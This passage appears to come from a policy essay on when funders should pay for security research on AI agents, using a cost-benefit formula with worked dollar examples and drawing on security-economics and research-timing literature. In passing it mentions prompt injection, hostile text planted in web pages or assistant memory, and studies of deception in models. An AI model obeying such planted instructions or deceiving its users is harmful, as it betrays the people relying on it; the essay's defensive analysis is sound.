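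### How much weight the rankings deserve

The rankings are most useful where different methods lead to the same result. Both O'Brien's survey and Gekker's workshop found confidential computing important but difficult, and that agreement is better evidence than its exact place in either list. However, the groups were not fully independent. Nichols and Nevo worked on both the 2025 agent agenda and the 2026 agenda, and another co-author of the 2026 agenda, Buck Shlegeris, gave feedback on O'Brien's survey. If people in the same circles all overestimate how quickly companies will give agents more autonomy, surveying more of them will not correct the error.

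Organisers of future research agendas could get more useful answers by asking experts to rate the same flaw twice, once for a summarizer and once for ten million agents that can make payments, and to estimate separately when the second deployment will arrive. Funders could then see whether experts disagree about the flaw itself or about the timing of the deployment. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) describes one effort to inform research priorities, a two-day meeting in April 2026.

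None of these rankings has a record of accuracy yet. O'Brien's tractability ratings looked two years ahead from early 2025, but they can be checked only in areas where someone spent about $10 million. The field's history is a reason for caution. Gekker and colleagues note that early AI security research focused mainly on adversarial machine learning. If surveyed in 2018, specialists in that area would probably have ranked adversarial examples near the top, but attackers have hardly used them since.

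## Deciding whether to fund the work now or later

Expert rankings can help a funder choose between projects, but they do not show when to start one. Money spent on early research is wasted if the deployment never arrives, but if the research starts late, companies may no longer be willing to change their products. A simple formula can express both risks in dollars. Waiting is usually better when attacks are easy to see, each one does limited damage, and companies can still change their products cheaply. Starting early is better when lock-in would keep companies from adopting a later defence. Funders need a separate rule for irreversible harm.

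### A formula for the choice

Suppose a funder is considering research on a flaw that will matter only if companies start using a certain kind of AI agent. The gain from acting now instead of waiting is:

gain = qH(r₁ − r₂) − (C₁ − qC₂)

- q is the chance that the deployment arrives.
- H is the loss it would cause if nobody had prepared.
- r₁ and r₂ are the shares of that loss that early and late work would prevent.
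- C₁ and C₂ are the costs of early and late work.

The first part of the formula is the extra loss that early work prevents, and the second is the extra cost of starting early. C₂ is multiplied by q because a funder who waits pays only if the deployment arrives.

Each share r is the proportion of deployments that adopt the defence, multiplied by the proportion of losses it prevents there. Suppose a quarter of deployments would adopt an early defence that prevents 40% of their losses. Then r₁ is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Researchers who start late can study the finished product, so their defence might prevent 60% of losses. But if only a tenth of deployments would still adopt it, r₂ is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. Any losses that occur before the late defence is ready reduce r₂ further.

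Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.4, H is $500 million, C₁ is $10 million and C₂ is $5 million. The expected loss is then $200 million. Early work prevents $20 million of that loss and late work prevents $12 million, a difference of $8 million. Early work costs $10 million for certain, while late work has an expected cost of $2 million. Early work therefore prevents $8 million more in losses but also costs $8 million more, so the two options are equally good for the funder.

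If lock-in halves late adoption to 5%, r₂ falls to 0.03. Early work then prevents $14 million more than late work, and acting now gains $6 million.

The formula can also be rearranged to show how likely the deployment must be before early work is the better choice:

break-even q = C₁ ÷ (H(r₁ − r₂) + C₂)

This is 40% in the original example and 25% with lock-in. A funder who cannot settle on a value for q may still be confident that it is above 25%.

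The result is very sensitive to adoption. A change of 0.01 in r₂ is worth $2 million, as much as the expected cost of the late research. Funders should therefore put at least as much effort into finding out who would adopt a defence, and how easily, as into checking research budgets. They also need to check that the early work is worth doing at all, which requires qHr₁ to exceed C₁. In the example, qHr₁ is $20 million and C₁ is $10 million.

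### Limits on how much protection is worth buying

One argument for restraint is that each extra dollar spent on security usually buys less protection than the one before. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The best amount minimises spending plus the remaining expected loss.

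Suppose a company expects to lose $1 million, and spending $250,000 would halve that loss. Under one of the standard formulas Gordon and Loeb consider, spending another $250,000 would reduce the loss only from $500,000 to about $333,000. The company would spend $250,000 to save about $167,000, so it should stop at the first $250,000.

For two broad classes of relationship between security spending and the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb proved that a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. Other mathematicians later extended the result to a wider class. Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend money, because it may be too expensive to protect. Similarly, a model flaw that resists every known form of training could be a poor place to spend money if a limit on payments would cost little.

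The early research in the example costs $10 million, below the 37% limit of $74 million (37% of $200 million). The limit also doesn't help the funder decide when to spend, because all decisions in Gordon and Loeb's analysis happen at once.

The limit can also be too low. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models an attacker who can try repeatedly and stops when further attempts are no longer profitable. In one example, a breach costs the defender 10 units and earns the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit and at first succeeds 75% of the time. The defender must spend 6.9 units to lower the success rate to about 10%, the point at which the attacker gives up. Under Gordon and Loeb's method, which considers a single threat, the same defender would spend only 1.7 units. An attacker who can send an AI agent a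 hundred emails is closer to the repeat attacker in Ebel and Mitra's model.

Ebel and Mitra also mention earlier work showing that the limit can fail when the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. Research often follows this pattern, because a project may need several years of funding before it produces anything a company can use.

### The value of waiting for information

A funder who waits may learn whether the danger is real before paying to prevent it. Economists call this advantage option value. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a company considering whether to hire security consultants for $1 million a year. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which.

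If the company hires them immediately, it expects to save 12 months × $120,000, or $1.44 million, which leaves $440,000 after the $1 million fee. If it waits a month, it can hire them only if the saving turns out to be high. By waiting, it gains 11 × $200,000 − $1 million = $1.2 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $600,000, which is $160,000 more than it expects from hiring immediately.

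Better information can reverse this. Suppose the company joins a group whose members share details of their own breaches, and this lets it predict the saving correctly 85% of the time. It can hire the consultants at once when the predicted saving is high and wait when it is low, for an average gain of $646,000. Acting on the prediction is better than simply waiting only if the prediction is right more than 72% of the time. A funder could benefit in a similar way by funding a small study of which agents companies plan to sell before funding a full defence.

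The option value in the now-or-later formula comes from multiplying C₂ by q. If the funder had to commit today to paying for the late research, it would pay $5 million instead of an expected $2 million, so the freedom to cancel is worth $3 million.

However, unlike the consultants in the example, who are just as good at their job a month later, a defence for AI agents may be less effective if it is delayed, because companies may have built their accounting around unattended payments in the meantime. Waiting also leads some companies to act only after an attack. Gordon and colleagues point to the US retailer Target, which said after its 2013 data breach that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in more secure payment cards.

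### When reacting to attacks works well

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a stronger case for waiting. It proves that a defender who learns from attacks can eventually do almost as well as one who knew every weakness from the start and chose the best fixed defence.

In this model, a computer system is a map of routes an attacker could take. The defender has a fixed budget, and spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack. At first the defender knows none of the routes. After each attack, the defender moves some money to the route the attacker used, taking earlier attacks into account too. The attacker can see the whole allocation before choosing where to attack next.

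Over many attacks, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence. The main part of the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks, so halving it takes four times as many attacks.

Reacting can be better than planning if the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose a system has ten equally exposed parts and only one is worth attacking. A planner who does not know which one spreads the budget evenly, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected the valuable part. A defender who responds to attacks soon learns where to spend the money. Researchers who studied attacks on road signs and heart implants also had difficulty predicting what criminals would want.

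The proof depends on four conditions, and AI agents meet some of them better than others:

| Condition | Where agents may meet it | Where they may not |
|---|---|---|
| No single attack is catastrophic | Small fraudulent purchases | Control of a power grid |
| The defender can move money freely | Staff who review payments | Products that customers have built their systems around |
| The defender can see the attacks | Missing money | Data copied without a trace |
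| There are many attacks to learn from | Mass scams | One carefully planned theft |

The proof also assumes that the defender can buy something useful. In 2023 a company that noticed a prompt injection attack could not buy a reliable defence, because nobody had developed one. Barth and colleagues therefore make a good case for letting companies adjust existing protections as attacks appear, but a much weaker one for postponing research on new protections.

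### Research that AI could do later

Research may also become cheaper as AI does more of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve the results.

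Models are less reliable at deciding which research is worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read research published in several fields up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers people published in those fields in 2026. The agents often identified directions that people went on to pursue, but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these ideas were not simply opportunities people had missed.

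Cheaper research later is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. In the original example, late research has an expected cost of $2 million, so waiting would gain only $2 million even if AI made that research free. If AI instead halved the cost of both early and late research, acting now would be worth $4 million more than waiting, because the funder pays the full cost of early work but has only a 40% chance of paying for late work. The possibility that AI could rewrite customers' software to work with a new defence is more important, because that would reduce lock-in and raise r₂.

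Chen and colleagues' agents also had public tests that measured each failure. A flaw that depends on a future product often has no such test. A funder who expects AI to do most of the later research could pay people to build such tests now.

### Why products become harder to change

The main argument for early work is that a technology is harder to change once many people use it. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

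The formula reflects both parts of this dilemma. Researchers who start early may protect against the wrong attack, which lowers the technical effectiveness in r₁. Those who start later know more, but fewer companies will adopt their work, which lowers the adoption in r₂. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes much of the difficulty of acting later to people who depend on the technology and want it to continue. For AI agents, these would include customers who have laid off the clerks who approved payments.

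Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several options open and choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and correct, rather than try to predict everything. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling also report the criticism that the dilemma divides development too sharply into early and late stages. Much of the useful work may happen in between, while a product is in trials and its makers are still deciding what it should do.

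This suggests spending a small amount now to make later changes easier. Suppose a $1 million project gives companies a standard way to tighten their agents' permissions remotely, and this raises r₂ from 0.03 to 0.05. With an expected loss of $200 million, the improvement is worth $4 million. General Motors needed nearly five years to protect its cars partly because it had to develop a way to update them remotely. Agent software is usually easier to update, but customers can still resist a new restriction.

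### Which work should come first

In a 2014 essay on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best time to do a piece of work depends on what kind of work it is. Distant threats are hard to see clearly, so people may solve the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specialised research done decades early could be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

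Other work gains from an early start. Finding out which problem matters is more useful before people have spent years on the wrong one. Training researchers early gives them longer to use their skills, and a growing field can attract more people and money. Some research also has stages that each depend on the one before. Ord was least certain how many extra years this dependence justified.

For agent security, Ord's argument supports early spending on researchers, testing methods and studies of future products more than on a defence for one product. But Ord was considering risks decades away, and agents may gain new tools within months. A product planned for next year is fairly easy to foresee, so the case for delaying specialised work on it is weaker.

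In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) adds a reason to prepare for early arrival even when it is unlikely. If a threat arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so additional work matters more. He assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

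Suppose a type of agent has a 20% chance of arriving within two years and an 80% chance of arriving later. By the time it arrives, researchers will have spent $5 million on defences in the first case and $50 million in the second. An extra $1 million increases the total by 20% in the first case and 2% in the second. Multiplying these increases by the probabilities gives 4% and 1.6%, so preparing for the early arrival is 2.5 times as valuable, even though it is less likely.

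Cotton-Barratt applied this to human-level AI, comparing work aimed at its arrival within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival in the following 50. Using his colleagues' median guesses, he found that work on early arrival was about three times as valuable. But when he assumed instead that work done today would make the field grow, work on later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. The guesses varied widely, and he did not treat the results as conclusive. The results support putting some, but not all, of the money into unlikely early deployments.

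The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also concludes that funders should probably spend more now on making highly capable AI safe. Money that a funder plans to spend later may not be there when it is needed. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper mentions, collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

### The latest time to start

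Mosca's inequality, which compares the time needed for preparation with the time until a threat arrives, can be adapted to agents. A defence will be late if:

years of research + years of adoption > years until the deployment is common

The original inequality also has a term for data that attackers can record now and decrypt later. Most attacks on agents have no equivalent. Hostile text planted today on a web page or in an assistant's memory is a partial exception, because it could do more damage once the assistant gains new tools.

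Nobody knows the arrival date exactly, so a funder should try several. Suppose research takes three years and adoption two, and payment agents are equally likely to become common in three, six or ten years. The table shows how long users would be without the defence:

| Agents become common in | Exposure if work starts now | Exposure if work starts in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 years | 4 years |
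| 6 years | None | 1 year |
| 10 years | None | None |
| Average | 8 months | 1 year 8 months |

A two-year delay adds one year of exposure on average, because in some cases there was time to spare. The inequality shows when a defence would be late, but a funder still needs the now-or-later formula to decide whether avoiding the extra losses is worth the cost.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 billion the same as a certain loss of $50 million. This is reasonable for stolen money that an insurer can replace, but it is a poor way to judge a failure that kills hospital patients or leaves a country without electricity for weeks.

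The main arguments for waiting do not cover catastrophic attacks. Gordon and Loeb state that their analysis excludes catastrophic losses, and Barth and colleagues note that after a catastrophic attack there may be no next round in which the defender can use what it learned. In these cases, a funder who waits can still choose how to spend the money but may lose the chance to prevent the harm, which changes the option value argument.

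A better approach is to set a limit on the acceptable chance of irreversible harm and look for the cheapest way to stay within it. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the deployment has a 40% chance of arriving and then a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is 0.4%, four times the limit. Research that reduced the 1% to 0.25% would be enough. A rule that kept agents away from the controls until someone had produced a defence would also be enough, and might cost much less. A research funder usually cannot impose such a rule, so it should not rely on one unless a regulator or the operator has committed to it.

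This approach could justify almost any project if funders accepted every imaginable catastrophe. Researchers should have to describe who would carry out the attack, how they would reach the system and why existing safeguards would fail. For an accidental catastrophe, they should have to describe a believable sequence of events that would lead to it.

### Whether early publication helps attackers

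Some people object that research on future attacks gives criminals ideas. This seems to have happened with the test attack on Cline's coding agent. More generally, publishing a software flaw tends to lead to more attacks but also earlier fixes.

Publishing an attack is least dangerous before the deployment exists, because attackers have nothing to attack and developers can still change the design. The danger grows if the product is released without a defence while a working attack is still online. If publication increased the $500 million loss by 1%, the expected cost would be about $2 million, given a 40% chance of deployment. That is a third of the $6 million gain in the lock-in example, and enough to make waiting better in the original one.

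Researchers can reduce this drawback by publishing the type of flaw and the defence while giving the working attack only to developers, with a deadline for fixing the flaw. Developers could also share details in a closed group that excludes companies that contribute nothing, as in Gordon and colleagues' example. Complete secrecy has a drawback too, because when researchers did not name General Motors, other carmakers could assume that the flaw was somebody else's problem. Funders should therefore support early publication in most cases, but not the automatic release of attack tools.

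### Whether false alarms cost too much credibility

Another objection is that people will stop listening to researchers whose warnings do not come true. Cotton-Barratt recognises this risk, noting that if a threat with a 1% chance does not arrive, people will usually decide afterwards that the chance was close to zero. Researchers may avoid such work for fear of looking foolish, and a field that seems too confident about an early danger may struggle to get attention for a later one. He thinks researchers can guard against this but does not explain how.

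Researchers can state how likely a deployment is by publishing a probability, a date and a clear condition. For example, a researcher might give a 40% chance that at least a million agents will pay invoices without approval by the end of 2030. Readers would then know that the researcher thinks the deployment probably won't arrive by that date, and they could check the forecast later. If a funder supported ten independent projects, each preparing for a deployment with a 40% chance of arriving, it should expect about four of the deployments to arrive. Real projects are not independent, because a general loss of interest in agents could prevent all ten deployments.

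Careful wording will not completely remove the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm makes companies slightly less willing to adopt the next defence, reducing its r₁ from 0.10 to 0.09. On another project with an expected loss of $200 million, this would cost $2 million. With a 60% chance that the first deployment does not arrive, the expected cost is $1.2 million. That is a good reason to avoid warnings about weakly supported projects, but it is less than the $6 million gain in the lock-in example.

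### Two proposals compared

Suppose a funder receives two proposals. The first is for a general method of testing whether agents follow instructions hidden in the material they read. The second is for a filter designed for one company's planned invoice agent. The illustrative estimates are:

| | General test | Filter for one product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deployment (q) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Loss without preparation (H) | $500 million | $200 million |
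| Share prevented by early work (r₁) | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Share prevented by late work (r₂) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Cost of early work (C₁) | $6 million | $4 million |
| Cost of late work (C₂) | $4 million | $3 million |
| Gain from acting now | $5.2 million | −$1.4 million |

The general test prevents a smaller share of the loss because it only finds weaknesses, which developers then have to fix. But it would be useful for many products, and at least one of them will probably be deployed. The funder should start it now.

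The filter prevents a larger share of the loss, but the company may never release the product. If it does, it could still add the filter through an update, so doing the work later is nearly as good as doing it now. The funder should therefore wait, and fund the filter if the company releases the product.

Both decisions depend on guesses that the funder can check against real deployments. For the general test, researchers could try an early version on three agents that companies already use and compare the results with attacks that skilled testers find by hand. They should also check whether the developers fix the weaknesses. If the test missed many attacks, or developers ignored the results, r₁ might fall to 0.045. Acting now would then lose $0.8 million, and the funder should pause the project.

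For the filter, the funder should find out whether the company has begun trials in which the agent pays invoices without approval. Early work is the better choice if the chance of release is above about 31%. The funder should also ask how many trial customers have rebuilt their accounting around the agent and whether the company could add a filter without breaking those systems. If lock-in reduced r₂ from 0.20 to 0.10, acting now would gain $2.6 million even with a 20% chance of release.

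Such checks are worth paying for. If the funder could learn for certain whether the company would release the product, and still had time to do the early work, that knowledge would be worth up to $1.8 million more than waiting. A real check would be less certain and so worth less, but interviews with the company and its trial customers might cost only $100,000.

The funder should repeat the checks whenever the company adds a tool or removes an approval step. If the agent gained control of something more dangerous than invoices, such as a hospital's drug orders, the funder would also have to apply the limit on irreversible harm, even if the formula still favoured waiting.
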